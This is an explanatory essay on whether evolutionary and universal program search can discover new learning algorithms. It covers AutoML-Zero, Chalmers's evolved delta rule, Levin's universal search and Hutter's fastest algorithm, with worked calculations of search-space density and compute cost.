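# Whether open-ended program search can discover genuinely new learning algorithms

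## What is being searched, and what is in dispute?

A learning algorithm is a procedure that changes a model in response to data or reward so that the model performs better on later cases. The model usually consists of numbers, called weights, and a recipe for turning inputs into outputs. The learning algorithm adjusts the weights. The best-known learning algorithm is gradient descent, which moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error and is used to train nearly all of today's neural networks. People worked it out by hand, as they did almost every other learning algorithm in common use.

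Since about 1990, researchers have tried to get computers to design learning algorithms through program search, which generates many candidate programs, scores them by running them, and uses the scores to choose what to try next. These searches have rediscovered gradient descent and many other known methods. Researchers still dispute whether they can find methods that are new in kind, and the answer affects two forecasts about AI. One is about research agents, which are AI systems that propose ideas, write code, run experiments and interpret results. The other is about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system's improvements raise its ability to make further improvements. Both forecasts allow for more progress if machines can find better ways to learn.

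### A learning algorithm in six lines

Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of measurements, called features. If an example has the features 1 and 2 and the correct answer is 5, the algorithm has to find a weight for each feature so that the weighted sum equals 5.

Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, a project at Google Brain, wrote learning algorithms as programs with three functions. Setup runs once and puts starting values into memory. Predict turns the features of an example into an output. Learn compares that output with the correct answer and changes the memory. In this format, linear regression by gradient descent looks like this:

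```
def Setup():
    s2 = 0.1            # learning rate
def Predict():          # v0 holds the features
    s1 = dot(v0, v1)    # v1 holds the weights
def Learn():            # s0 holds the correct answer
    s3 = s0 - s1        # error
    s3 = s2 * s3        # scale the error
    v2 = s3 * v0        # multiply by the features
    v1 = v1 + v2        # change the weights
```

Names that begin with s stand for single numbers and names that begin with v for lists of numbers (vectors). The operation "dot" multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. All memory starts at zero, so the first prediction is 0 and the first error is 5. Running Predict and Learn three times on the same example gives:

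| Pass | Weights before | Prediction | Error | Change to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | 5 | (0.5, 1) |
| 2 | (0.5, 1) | 2.5 | 2.5 | (0.25, 0.5) |
| 3 | (0.75, 1.5) | 3.75 | 1.25 | (0.125, 0.25) |

The error halves each time. Write $w$ for the weights, $x$ for the features, $y$ for the correct answer and $\eta$ for the learning rate. The four lines of Learn then amount to

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(y - w \cdot x)\,x .$$

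This is gradient descent because the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}(y - w \cdot x)^2$ has gradient $-(y - w \cdot x)\,x$, and the update moves $w$ in the opposite direction. Each step multiplies the error by $1 - \eta\,|x|^2$, which here is $1 - 0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$.

The program, though, uses only a subtraction, two multiplications and an addition, and never takes a derivative. This is why a search with no calculus among its operations can still find gradient descent.

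One example cannot determine two weights, because the pair (5, 0) also gives the answer 5, as do infinitely many others. The algorithm needs many examples, and a fair score must come from examples it did not train on.

### The search around it

Program search wraps the first loop, which changes only the weights, in an outer loop that changes the six lines themselves. Researchers call this meta-learning when the outer loop improves a learning algorithm by training. *DiscoGen* (2026) notes that in much of that work the resulting rule is a neural network, and so a black box. The kind of program search discussed here produces code that a person can read, at least with some effort.

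The search builds candidate programs from basic operations called primitives. Real and colleagues chose 65 primitives by imagining a school curriculum that stops short of calculus. These cover arithmetic, trigonometry, vectors and matrices, averages, and random numbers, but exclude derivatives and every concept specific to machine learning. The search space is the set of all programs that can be written with these primitives in the three-function format. A search is open-ended to the extent that it places few restrictions on the form of the answer and does not target a particular algorithm.

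To score a candidate, the computer clears the memory and runs Setup. It then runs Predict and Learn, in that order, on each training example in turn. Finally, it runs Predict alone on a separate set of validation examples and averages the errors. Predict receives the features of the current example but not its answer, because otherwise a program could score perfectly by copying the answer into the output.

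A search ranks candidate programs by a score called fitness. Real and colleagues used the median result over several tasks. When they used only one task, their search settled on a program with the right weights written into it, which solves the task without learning anything. Because a search has to score enormous numbers of programs, it usually relies on proxy tasks, which are smaller tasks that take less compute and stand in for the one that matters. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real and colleagues took these from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny labelled photographs, and compressed each image from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256.

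New candidates come from mutation, a random change to an existing program. *AutoML-Zero* chose at random among three kinds of mutation: inserting or removing an instruction, replacing every instruction in one function with random ones, or changing one argument of one instruction. If that argument was a constant, the search multiplied it by a random factor between 0.5 and 2 and, one time in ten, flipped its sign.

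Small changes of this sort can have very different effects on the six-line program. Doubling the learning rate to 0.2 makes it fit the example above in a single step, but on an example with the features 3 and 2, the same change makes the error grow by a factor of 1.6 with every pass. Flipping the sign of the rate moves the weights in the wrong direction, so the error rises from 5 to 7.5 and keeps growing. Replacing v0 with v1 in the third line of Learn prevents any learning, because the update becomes a multiple of the weights, which start at zero and therefore never change. These effects are hard to predict from how much of the text has changed, so the search has to run each candidate.

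### One cycle of evolution

Evolutionary search is program search that copies good candidates with small changes and discards others. *AutoML-Zero* uses the version from *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018). For example, a population might contain five programs, listed here from oldest to newest with invented accuracy scores: A 0.61, B 0.58, C 0.72, D 0.55, E 0.66. One cycle runs as follows.

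1. Draw a few programs at random, say B, D and E.
2. Copy the best of those drawn, which is E.
3. Mutate the copy, train and score the result (call it F, with 0.64), and add it to the population.
4. Remove the oldest program, A.

C, the best program, plays no part in this cycle because it was not drawn. The search removes A even though B and D have lower scores. Two cycles later it also removes C, whatever C's score, and C's code survives only in copies made in the meantime.

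The search removes the oldest program in the population, even if it performs well. Older versions of the method removed the worst program in the sample, so good programs could stay in the population for the whole experiment. Real, Aggarwal and colleagues argue that removing the oldest makes the search explore more widely instead of closing in too early on whatever did well at the start. The sample size also affects how widely the search explores. With a sample of one, the procedure is a kind of random search, and with a large sample it copies the current best programs almost every time. *AutoML-Zero* generally sampled 10 programs from populations of 100 to 1,000, and its searches from scratch began with programs that contained no instructions.

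Two more terms describe how hard such a search is. Density is the fraction of programs in a search space that reach a stated standard, for instance "predicts better than linear regression". A prior is a search's tendency to try some programs before others, expressed as a probability for each program. Even a search that looks blind has a prior. For example, Real and colleagues made removing an instruction twice as likely as adding one, to stop programs from growing needlessly, so their search favours short programs.

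### Tuning, assembling and starting from scratch

AutoML (automated machine learning) covers projects of very different ambition. The most modest is tuning, or hyperparameter optimisation, in which a person supplies the algorithm and the computer looks for good settings. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) describes this as a search over continuous or categorical values. In the program above, tuning could change only the 0.1.

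Architecture search assembles models from parts that people designed. In the search space that Real, Aggarwal and colleagues used, an image classifier is a stack of repeated modules. The search algorithm selects each module's wiring and its operations, which come from a short list of convolutions (filters that slide across an image) and pooling steps (which summarise small patches of it). People fixed how the modules are stacked and how the network learns. Even within these limits, the search produced a classifier that reached 83.9% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, a record at the time.

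Such a search cannot use parts that are not on its list. *AutoSOTA* (2026) calls this a "closed-world assumption" and concludes that traditional AutoML cannot invent new algorithmic structures. People also restrict these spaces for a practical reason, which is to make good solutions plentiful. Real and colleagues observe that good solutions are so plentiful that sophisticated search methods are often only slightly better than random choice.

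Searching for whole algorithms from primitives means giving up ready-made components. Real and Liang (2020), in a blog post also titled *AutoML-Zero*, compare it to building a house from bricks and mortar instead of prefabricated rooms. More designs are possible, but a good one is harder to find. Early work avoided this difficulty by searching for only one piece of the algorithm. In 1994 Samy Bengio and colleagues used addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to evolve a formula for updating the weights of a four-neuron network, but they supplied the network themselves. *AutoML-Zero* supplied neither a network nor a gradient.

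Since then, searches have allowed a wider range of programs. *RecRSI* (2026) describes a progression from the mathematical operations of *AutoML-Zero* to systems such as FunSearch, in which a language model writes the candidate programs. *AutoSOTA* searches the entire source code of an existing research project. It claims that this turns routine tuning into real methodological innovation, which is one of the points in dispute.

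### The dispute

Real and Liang wrote in July 2020 that they had "yet to evolve fundamentally new algorithms". The search results that Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) listed in an award entry for *AutoML-Zero* support this. They include gradient descent, linear regression, adding noise to the inputs, rescaling gradients to a standard length, and an equivalent of averaging the weights over the course of training. All of these are rediscoveries of methods that people already knew. The team entered the work in an award category for results that had counted as achievements when someone first found them.

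Real and Liang did not see this limit as permanent. They called the work preliminary and expected search spaces to become more inclusive and results to improve as hardware became more powerful and search methods more efficient. They were "excited at the prospects" of discovering novel algorithms.

There is no agreed test for whether an algorithm is "fundamentally new", and the question comes up for recent systems too. *EVIL* (2026), which used a language model to evolve algorithms for predicting sequences of events, says that the novelty of its algorithms is difficult to assess because they combine known concepts and experts may already know similar ones. Still, most of the disagreement is about why searches have so often returned what people already had. There are three competing explanations.

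According to the resource answer, the searches have been too small. Programs that would count as new are longer and rarer than the familiar ones, so a search finds the familiar ones first and runs out of time. Real and colleagues lean towards this view in their award entry, where they hope the approach will spread as the world's computing capacity reaches "biological scales". If they are right, the same kind of search, with far more computing power or more efficient use of it, should eventually find new algorithms rather than rediscover known ones.

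The ceiling may instead come from the method itself. A search can return only programs that its primitives and format can express and that score well on its fitness measure. *AutoML-Zero* handles one example at a time, so it cannot express batch normalization, a standard technique that rescales a network's internal signals using statistics from a whole group of examples. Real and colleagues acknowledge an "implicit bias" of this sort in their search space. Low-compute proxy tasks may also lead a search to discard ideas that help only at a larger scale. More computing power would not help with either problem unless someone also changed the setup of the search.

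On the remaining view, success depends on the knowledge the search starts from. Random mutation uses no understanding of why algorithms work, whereas a human researcher, or a language model trained on what researchers have written, starts with strong expectations about what is worth trying. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) offers some support from a neighbouring field. In searches for better mathematical bounds, the search space mattered far more than the search algorithm, and expert knowledge in the prompts significantly affected efficiency. A better-informed search should therefore reach good programs that random mutation would almost never find. But that knowledge consists largely of existing methods, so the search may simply rediscover them.

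## How rare are programs that learn, and what did it cost to find them?

The neural network that *AutoML-Zero* rediscovered takes 14 instructions. For a rough idea of how many programs of that length exist, suppose that each instruction combines one of 58 operations (the number available to Predict and Learn in the project's main search) with three memory addresses, two to read and one to write, and that each address has ten possible values. One instruction then has $58 \times 10^3 = 58{,}000$ forms, and a sequence of 14 has

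$$58{,}000^{14} \approx 5 \times 10^{66},$$

or close to $10^{67}$.

This count is rough. It is too high because it includes instructions that *AutoML-Zero* does not allow. Single numbers (scalars), vectors and matrices (tables of numbers) have separate memory addresses, so an operation that adds vectors cannot read a matrix, and Setup can only write constants and random numbers. The main search had 8 scalar, 14 vector and 3 matrix addresses, and counting only the allowed instructions lowers the total to about $10^{54}$. The count is also too low in one respect, because it ignores the values of constants. It treats two programs that differ only in having learning rates of 0.1 and 10 as the same, though one may learn and the other diverge.

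The bigger problem is that many of these programs behave alike. If the network keeps its weights at matrix address 2 instead of 1, and every instruction changes to match, its behaviour stays the same. In the memory just described, renaming addresses alone gives more than 27 million copies of the network. Swapping two lines that do not depend on each other gives still more. The size of the space is therefore a poor guide to how hard the search is. The density of good programs is more useful, but it has to be measured by experiment.

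### How often a random program learns

*AutoML-Zero* measured how rare learning programs are by generating programs at random, scoring them, and counting those with a lower error than a hand-designed reference algorithm. The tasks were very easy, with eight random features, 1,000 training examples and 100 validation examples. The linear version was ordinary linear regression, and the affine version added a constant to the weighted sum. For both versions, the paper tested how hard it was to find the whole algorithm and how hard it was to find only the learning part. It then gave evolutionary search the same total number of programs to try.

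| What the search had to find | Random programs per acceptable one | Success rate of evolution relative to random search | Programs per success with evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning part, linear data | $10^6$ | 2.9 times | $3 \times 10^5$ |
| Whole algorithm, linear data | $10^7$ | 5.6 times | $2 \times 10^6$ |
| Learning part, affine data | $10^9$ | 150 times | $7 \times 10^6$ |
| Whole algorithm, affine data | $10^{12}$ | 23,000 times | $4 \times 10^7$ |

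The last column is the second divided by the third. For linear regression, where Learn needs only the four instructions shown earlier, about one random program in ten million beat the reference. Handling the constant in the affine version takes only one more addition in Predict and one more update in Learn, but it made acceptable programs 100,000 times rarer.

The work for random search grows a millionfold from the top of the table to the bottom, while the work for evolution grows about 130-fold. If anything, the comparison is unfair to evolution, because the team counted at most one success per evolutionary run. They did this because a single run can fill up with copies of one good program.

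These densities apply to a space that the team had narrowed to suit a known solution. They allowed only the operations that solution needs and fixed the number of lines in each function to match it. Without these simplifications, they write, random search would have found nothing. The figures of 1 in $10^7$ and 1 in $10^{12}$ come from the artificial regression tasks. *Beyond Neural Architecture Search*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, misreports them as the odds of finding a suitable model for the CIFAR-10 photographs. Programs that can sort photographs must be rarer still in the much larger space where the team looked for them.

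A toy calculation illustrates why evolution pulls ahead of random search as the task gets harder. Suppose that a solution needs four particular instructions and that a random instruction has one chance in 1,000 of being the right one for its line. Random search has to get all four right at once, which takes about $1{,}000^4 = 10^{12}$ tries. If each correct instruction raises the score by itself, evolution can find and keep them one at a time, which takes about $4 \times 1{,}000 = 4{,}000$ tries.

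Real tasks fall between these extremes, because many instructions are useless without a partner. In the six-line program, for example, the line that changes the weights doesn't help without the line that computes the error. Evolution has to find such pairs by luck. Its advantage over random search depends on how many of the changes needed to reach a good program improve the score on their own. If none do, evolution will do no better than random search, even if good programs are no rarer than in tasks where every change helps.

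### Two searches from the 1990s

Evolution had found learning rules thirty years earlier, in much smaller spaces. Chalmers (1990), in *The Evolution of Learning*, gave the search a network with a single layer of weights and asked it for a rule to change them. The rule could use four quantities: the current weight $w$, the input $a$ that arrives through it, the network's output $o$ and the correct answer $t$. It had to take the form

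$$\Delta w = k_0\,(k_1 w + k_2 a + k_3 o + k_4 t + k_5 wa + k_6 wo + k_7 wt + k_8 ao + k_9 at + k_{10} ot),$$

so the search only had to choose eleven coefficients. Chalmers encoded them in 35 bits, which makes $2^{35}$, or about 34 billion, possible settings.

His search kept a population of 40 strings of bits for 1,000 generations. Each generation, higher-scoring strings made more copies of themselves, pairs of strings swapped segments, and each bit had a 1% chance of flipping. To score the rule a string encoded, the computer created networks with random weights, trained each on one of about 20 small classification tasks for ten passes through the examples, and averaged the results. Chance performance scored 50% and perfect learning scored 100%.

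The first rules scored between 40% and 60%. After 1,000 generations, the best rule in a run typically scored between 80% and 98%. In perhaps a fifth of the runs, that rule was the delta rule, $\Delta w = \eta\,a\,(t - o)$, which people had known for decades. This is the update in the six-line program, except that the network's output passes through an S-shaped function.

Chalmers's encoding is simple enough that we can calculate exactly what fraction of settings give the delta rule. The rule needs $k_8$ and $k_9$ to be equal and opposite, $k_0$ to have the right sign, and every other coefficient to be zero. Counting all the learning rates and both ways of writing zero, 23,040 of the 34 billion settings meet these conditions, or about 1 in 1.5 million. Each run of the evolutionary search examined at most 40,000 settings, and roughly 20% of runs found the delta rule. Drawing 40,000 settings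 at random would find it less than 3% of the time, so the search's advantage is about sevenfold, in line with the easier rows of the table above.

He also varied the number of tasks. With only one task in the score, evolved rules reached 89.7% on that task but only 53% on new ones, barely above chance, because they had adapted to that task and were no longer a general way to learn. With about ten tasks the gap nearly closed, and with 20 the rules reached 92.3% on the tasks in the score and 91.9% on new ones. *AutoML-Zero* had the same problem when it scored programs on one task and found programs with the answer written into the code.

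Chalmers designed the formula with the delta rule in mind, and acknowledged that his encoding's ability to express the rule was "not, of course, entirely coincidental". He doubted that the approach would extend to backpropagation, the standard method for training networks with several layers, which passes the error backwards through the network to work out how each weight should change. He thought that evolving backpropagation would require either a highly complex encoding or one rigged in advance. To get around this, he suggested genetic programming, which evolves formulas of any shape instead of filling in the coefficients of a fixed one.

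*Use of genetic programming for the search of a new learning rule* (1994) took that route for the four-neuron network mentioned earlier. In previous work, Bengio, Bengio and Cloutier had optimised the coefficients of a rule whose form they chose themselves. This time they used genetic programming to search for the form as well, and it found better rules than their other methods had. The best one outperformed backpropagation on a given set of tasks, though the problems were small and the network was supplied. W. Langdon, who catalogued the paper for a bibliography of genetic programming, describes the rule as similar to backpropagation but with the differential cubed.

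### Rediscovering backpropagation

*AutoML-Zero* set out to find the network too. For their first test of this, Real and Liang generated data with "teacher" networks. A teacher takes eight features $x$, multiplies them by a matrix of random weights $M$, replaces every negative result with zero (an operation known as ReLU), and adds up what remains with a second set of random weights $u$. Its output serves as the correct answer:

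$$y = u \cdot \max(0, Mx).$$

This setup guarantees that the search space contains a good solution. Random search could not recover it from examples. Evolution, using scores from up to 100 different teachers, produced a program that has the same structure as the teachers and learns the weights by backpropagation.

To see what the program had to get right, write $e = y - \hat{y}$ for the error and $h = \max(0, Mx)$ for the intermediate values. Let $s$ be a list that has a 1 wherever $Mx$ is positive and a 0 elsewhere. Gradient descent then requires

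$$\Delta u = \eta\,e\,h, \qquad \Delta M = \eta\,e\,(u \odot s)\,x^{\top},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The second formula is the backpropagation step, because it uses $u$ to carry the error back to the first layer. The evolved program implements this formula correctly. For $u$ it uses a shortcut, $\Delta u = \eta\,e\,s$. It changes each second-layer weight according to whether the corresponding intermediate value was positive, and ignores how large it was. That is only an approximation to the gradient, but it was evidently good enough.

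The program contains no ready-made derivative, and someone once had to invent the same trick, but the search had a lot of help. The team allowed only operations that occur in a two-layer network trained by gradient descent: three for Setup, three for Predict and eight for Learn. They also fixed the number of lines and cut the memory to four scalars, eight vectors and two matrices. Ignoring constants, these rules allow about $10^{38}$ programs with the evolved network's 14-line layout. That is far too many to try, but 16 orders of magnitude fewer than the $10^{54}$ in the open space. The team reports one such experiment, so it is unclear how reliably the search succeeds. They also note that the choice of teachers and operations biases the result towards known algorithms.

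### The search on photographs

The main experiment removed most of this help. The search began with empty programs, could use 58 operations in both Predict and Learn, and could write up to 21 lines in Setup, 21 in Predict and 45 in Learn. Each task was to tell apart two classes of image, such as two kinds of object in CIFAR-10. The ten CIFAR-10 classes form 45 pairs, and the team used 36 for the search and 9 for choosing among the results. Each task had 8,000 training and 2,000 validation examples. A run used 10,000 processes, each on an ordinary processor core, and usually lasted five days. Half of the processes worked on the CIFAR-10 pairs and half on pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, because the team had found that variety helped.

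Real and Liang describe what happened over the course of a run. The earliest useful programs were linear models with fixed weights, which do not learn. Gradient descent came next, in a flawed form that later mutations repaired. One intermediate program shows why a flawed form can survive. It changes its weights by

$$w \leftarrow w + \left(y - \frac{\hat{y}}{1.3}\right) x.$$

The correct error is $y - \hat{y}$, but this program subtracts only 77% of its prediction. Because the answers are 0 or 1 and the predictions fall between them, the result still has the right sign, so the program raises its prediction when the answer is 1 and lowers it when the answer is 0. The size of the error is wrong, but this does limited harm when the task is to decide between two classes. The program is therefore a usable stepping stone, and a later mutation can fix the remaining fault. Some stepping stones later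 disappear, such as the ReLU, which the run discovered but the best final program does not use.

Of 20 runs, 13 produced a program that beat the reference, a two-layer neural network trained by gradient descent, on the pairs held back from the search. The team tested the best program on full-size CIFAR-10 images. They first retuned all its constants because some, such as the learning rate, no longer suited the larger images. They tuned the two hand-designed competitors with as much computing power as they had used to evolve and tune the program. The team also compared the three on pairs of classes from other image collections.

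| Two-class accuracy | Best evolved program | Two-layer network | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.06% | 82.22% | 77.65% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 88.12% | 85.14% | 59.58% |
| ImageNet, reduced in size | 80.78% | 78.44% | 76.44% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 98.60% | 98.21% | 97.90% |

On CIFAR-10 the accuracies varied by only 0.10 to 0.22 points between repeats with different random seeds, so a lead of 1.84 points is too large to be noise. The lead on the other collections matters more, because the search did not use them. But the comparison was easy to win, because the competitors are among the simplest methods available and the evolved program is the best of 20 runs. The program could not have used the techniques behind serious image classifiers, since its operations cannot express them.

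The best program the search found had 26 lines, nine of which had no effect on its predictions. After cleaning it up, the team took six features they suspected mattered, removed them one at a time, retuned the constants and measured how much accuracy fell. Four of the six turned out to matter.

The program adds up every version of its weights from training and makes its final predictions with the sum. Removing this feature lowered the score by 4.11 points, the largest drop for any feature. In classification, a sum of weights gives the same decisions as their average, and researchers had used weight averaging since the early 1990s. But the evolved program does this in an odd way that relies on the fixed order in which the test calls its functions. The end of Predict replaces the working weights with the sum, and the start of Learn restores them. During training the two functions alternate,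 so the swap has no effect. In validation Learn never runs, so the sum stays in place.

The program also multiplies input features with each other. Its output has the form $a^{\top} W b$, where $a$ and $b$ are two slightly different copies of the input and $W$ is a matrix of weights. This lets it respond to combinations, such as two patches that are both dark, which a plain weighted sum cannot do. Removing the multiplication lowered the score by 1.46 points. The program also rescales the gradient by its length so that examples with large values do not dominate the updates, which raised the score by 1.20 points.

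The program adds random noise to one copy of the input and subtracts the same noise from the other, giving $a = x + u$ and $b = x - u$. The team suspects that this keeps the program from fitting its training examples too closely. Removing the noise lowered the score by 0.16 points. They class this as a large drop, which seems too strong given that repeats of the final test varied by 0.10 points.

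All four are rediscoveries, but the search assembled them without anyone putting them on a list of parts.

### Does the search respond to the task?

These techniques might turn up by luck, with people then picking out the ones they recognise. To test this, Real and Liang changed the task and checked whether the programs changed with it. To save time, they started the searches from the rediscovered two-layer network instead of empty programs. They ran each version 30 times and compared the results with 30 control runs on the unchanged task.

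| Change to the task | What evolved | With the change | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 training examples instead of 800 | Noise added before the ReLU | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| 10 passes through the data instead of 100 | A learning rate that falls over time | 30 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Ten classes instead of two | A learning rate computed from the average weight | 24 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

A program can simply memorise a small set of examples, and noise makes that harder. Researchers call this arrangement a noisy ReLU. The search found it in only about a quarter of the runs. The team reports a probability below 0.0005 that chance alone would produce such a difference from the control runs. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, gives about 0.002, so chance is still an unlikely explanation.

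The result for short training is much stronger. When time is limited, it pays to take large steps at first and small ones later. The code that Real and Liang print for this has a single line in Learn, which replaces the learning rate $s$ with $\arctan(s)$ after every example. For small $s$, $\arctan(s) \approx s - s^3/3$, so the rate shrinks a little each time. After $n$ steps it is approximately

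$$s_n \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1/s_0^2 + 2n/3}}.$$

The learning rate starts at 0.37 and falls to about 0.12 after 100 steps and about 0.014 after 8,000, the full length of training. The team describes the curve as nearly exponential, but over a long run the rate falls more slowly than that, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. A person would be unlikely to think of using an arctangent here, but its effect, a decaying learning rate, was already textbook advice.

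For ten classes, the programs set the learning rate to the sine of the absolute value of the mean weight. The team does not know why this helps. Of the three adaptations, this is the only one for which they name no precedent, but they do not claim it as a discovery.

Together, the controls are good evidence that the search responds to the problem it is given. Real and Liang compare this to a machine that invents a hammer when shown nails and a needle when shown thread. The comparison is fair, though these searches started from a working network and only had to modify it.

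### What the search cost

One run on photographs uses 10,000 cores for five days, which is 50,000 core-days, or about 137 core-years. If all 20 runs were this size, the total would be roughly 2,700 core-years.

The number of programs tried is less certain. The team gives a speed of 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second on each core. Five days have 432,000 seconds, so

$$10^4 \times 432{,}000 \times (2{,}000 \text{ to } 10{,}000) \approx 9 \times 10^{12} \text{ to } 4 \times 10^{13}.$$

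This is an upper estimate, because it assumes that every core always ran at the stated speed, even on the larger tasks. In their award entry, Real and Liang put the figure for a single experiment at $10^{12}$ programs, or about 230 per second on each core. Even the higher estimate is a tiny fraction of the $10^{54}$ programs with 14 lines, and the search allowed much longer ones.

Reaching such speeds took engineering. Besides shrinking the images, Real and Liang made four changes to the basic evolutionary method:

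- Processes exchange programs from time to time, so that a good find can spread.
- Before scoring a program in full, the computer trains it on ten examples, tests it on ten more and turns the 20 predictions into a fingerprint. If it has seen the fingerprint before, it reuses the old score. This made the search about four times faster.
- Half of the processes work on handwritten digits.
- The computer stops testing a program early if it fails to clear a hurdle, which rises as the population improves. This gave another factor of about five.

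Many programs behave alike, which made the count at the start of this section unreliable. The fingerprint deals with this problem, but the search still keeps the duplicates. Two programs with the same behaviour can have different code, so the next mutation may improve only one of them.

The paper's supplement shows how much these changes mattered at three sizes of search. For these tests the team went back to using only the operations needed for a neural network trained by gradient descent, and reduced the images to 16 numbers each. A run counted as a success if its best program beat such a network.

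| Processes | Successful runs, basic method | Successful runs, all four changes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 53% |

The basic method never succeeded, even with 1,000 processes. At that size, exchanging programs alone produced no successes either. Adding fingerprints raised the success rate to 13%, adding the digits raised it to 27%, and adding hurdles raised it to 53%. With only 30 runs per setting, each rate is uncertain by up to 18 points, but the overall rise is too large to be chance.

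In a further series of shorter runs, about 12 hours each, the team counted how often the search beat a linear classifier. The basic method did so in 26% of runs with 100 processes and the improved method in 23% of runs with 10, so better engineering helped roughly as much as ten times the hardware. The improved method beat a neural network much less often, in 3% of runs with 10 processes and 11% with 100.

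People also had to work out what the evolved code did and find the constants in it that fit the small search tasks too closely. The team calls this analysis time-consuming and leaves automating it to future work.

They also expected the search to need less computing over time, and cited architecture search as a precedent. Comparable experiments in that field went from hundreds of graphics processors to one within two years, which they attributed to better search spaces. But architecture search uses ready-made parts, and a search that starts from basic operations would become less open-ended if it did the same.

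## What can be proved about the limits of program search?

Real and Liang expected program search to become more efficient over time. How much more efficient it can get is partly a mathematical question. Some theorems guarantee that a search will succeed and put an upper bound on the computation it needs, while others describe problems that a certain kind of search cannot solve. All of these theorems depend on conditions that a search for learning algorithms often doesn't meet.

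### Levin's universal search

If either of two programs might solve a problem and nobody knows which is faster, alternating between them takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone. In 1973 Leonid Levin extended this method to all programs at once. It works for problems whose answers are easy to check, such as splitting a number into factors, where multiplying the factors verifies the answer.

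There are infinitely many programs, so they cannot all get the same share of computing time. In Levin's scheme, a program $p$ whose code is $l(p)$ bits long gets the fraction $2^{-l(p)}$. (The code has to mark its own end, which keeps the shares from adding up to more than one.) Whenever a program produces an answer, the search checks it and stops if it is right. If $p$ solves the problem in time $t(p)$, including the check, then by the bound in Hutter (2002), *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, the whole search takes at most

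$$2^{l(p)} \times t(p).$$

*Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) describes a version that works in rounds. In round $i$, every program $p$ of at most $i$ bits runs for $2^{i - l(p)}$ steps, where $l(p)$ is its length in bits. A 10-bit program that needs 64 steps finishes in round 16, because $2^{16-10} = 64$, and so does a 6-bit program that needs 1,024 steps. Adding one bit to a program's length delays it by one round, as does doubling its running time. In *Randomness Conservation Inequalities*, Levin (1984) measured programs by their length plus the logarithm of their running time. He stated that trying candidates in order of this measure is the fastest way to solve any search problem, within a constant factor.

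To apply this to learning algorithms, we need a test that a computer can run, such as "scores above 90% on these tasks". If any program passes the test, Levin's search will find one, whether or not people already know the algorithm. So no general barrier keeps program search from finding new learning algorithms, provided that a test can recognise them.

Levin's search is limited by its constant factor, $2^{l(p)}$, where $l(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits. This factor doesn't grow with the problem, but it can be astronomically large. For example, evolutionary search is itself a program, so Levin's search will eventually run it. If its code takes 1,000 bits, Levin's search could take $2^{1000}$, or about $10^{301}$, times as long as evolutionary search alone.

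### What a prior buys

The time shares in Levin's scheme are a prior. Code that is $l$ bits long has probability $2^{-l}$, and a search that draws programs with these probabilities needs about $2^l$ trials to hit a particular one. But a search can use other probabilities too. For the 14-instruction network from *AutoML-Zero*, the number of trials depends on how likely the search is to pick the right instruction for each line:

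| Chance of the right instruction | Bits per instruction | Trials for 14 instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 58,000 | 15.8 | $5 \times 10^{66}$ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | $10^{42}$ |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | $10^{28}$ |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | $10^{14}$ |

The top row is the blind search from the previous section. The bottom row is a search that can narrow each line to ten plausible instructions. This search needs $10^{14}$ trials, about a hundred times as many as Real and Liang reported for one experiment. No improvement in hardware could make up the difference between the two searches. In the blind search, each additional instruction multiplies the work by 58,000.

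A prior that favours some instructions must give less probability to others, because probabilities add up to one. Suppose that, for each line, a prior gives five familiar instructions a chance of 1 in 10 each and spreads the remaining half evenly over all 58,000, or 1 in 116,000 each. A program of 14 familiar instructions still takes about $10^{14}$ trials to find. If one of the 14 is unfamiliar, it takes about $10^{18}$, and if four are, about $2 \times 10^{30}$. Such a search is good at finding new arrangements of familiar instructions but very bad at finding algorithms that need unfamiliar ones.

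Splitting search time equally between the informed prior and the blind one protects against a misleading prior, because the search then takes at most twice as long as it would with the better of the two. But when the informed prior does mislead, the search is no faster than the blind search in the top row.

The programming language also acts as a prior. Levin (2022), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem or predicting the Higgs boson?*, warns that every redundant bit the language requires doubles the search time. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a guide to the field, credits Jürgen Schmidhuber with the first practical versions of Levin's search. He chose the language carefully, trained the search on problems of increasing difficulty and reused subroutines from the easier ones. These methods give the search knowledge that Levin's original scheme lacks.

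Levin's search uses only whether each candidate passed, so the table shows how much computation it takes to guess whole programs. The table does not set a lower limit on the computation evolution needs, because evolution can build on partial successes.

### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Hutter found a way to replace the enormous multiplier with a factor of 5. His algorithm starts from a program or formal specification $p^*$ and looks for a faster program that provably computes the same thing. It runs three processes side by side:

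- One process, with 10% of the computing time, writes out all possible proofs. Whenever a proof establishes that some program $p$ does the same as $p^*$ within a time limit $t_p$, the process adds $p$ to a list.
- Another, also with 10%, calculates the time limits of the listed programs for the input at hand.
- The last, with 80%, runs whichever program currently has the lowest limit, first for one step, then for two, four, eight and so on, until a program finishes.

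For an input $x$, the total time is at most

$$5\,t_p(x) + d_p \cdot \mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p,$$

where $\mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x)$ is the time it takes to calculate the limit and $d_p$ and $c_p$ do not depend on $x$. The bound holds for every program $p$ that has the required proof, including the fastest. Hutter's example is multiplying two $n \times n$ tables of numbers. The school method takes about $2n^3$ steps, and the best method he cites takes on the order of $n^{2.81}$. If a provably correct method with $n^2 \log n$ steps exists, his algorithm will match it on large tables, up to the factor of 5, even though nobody has discovered it.

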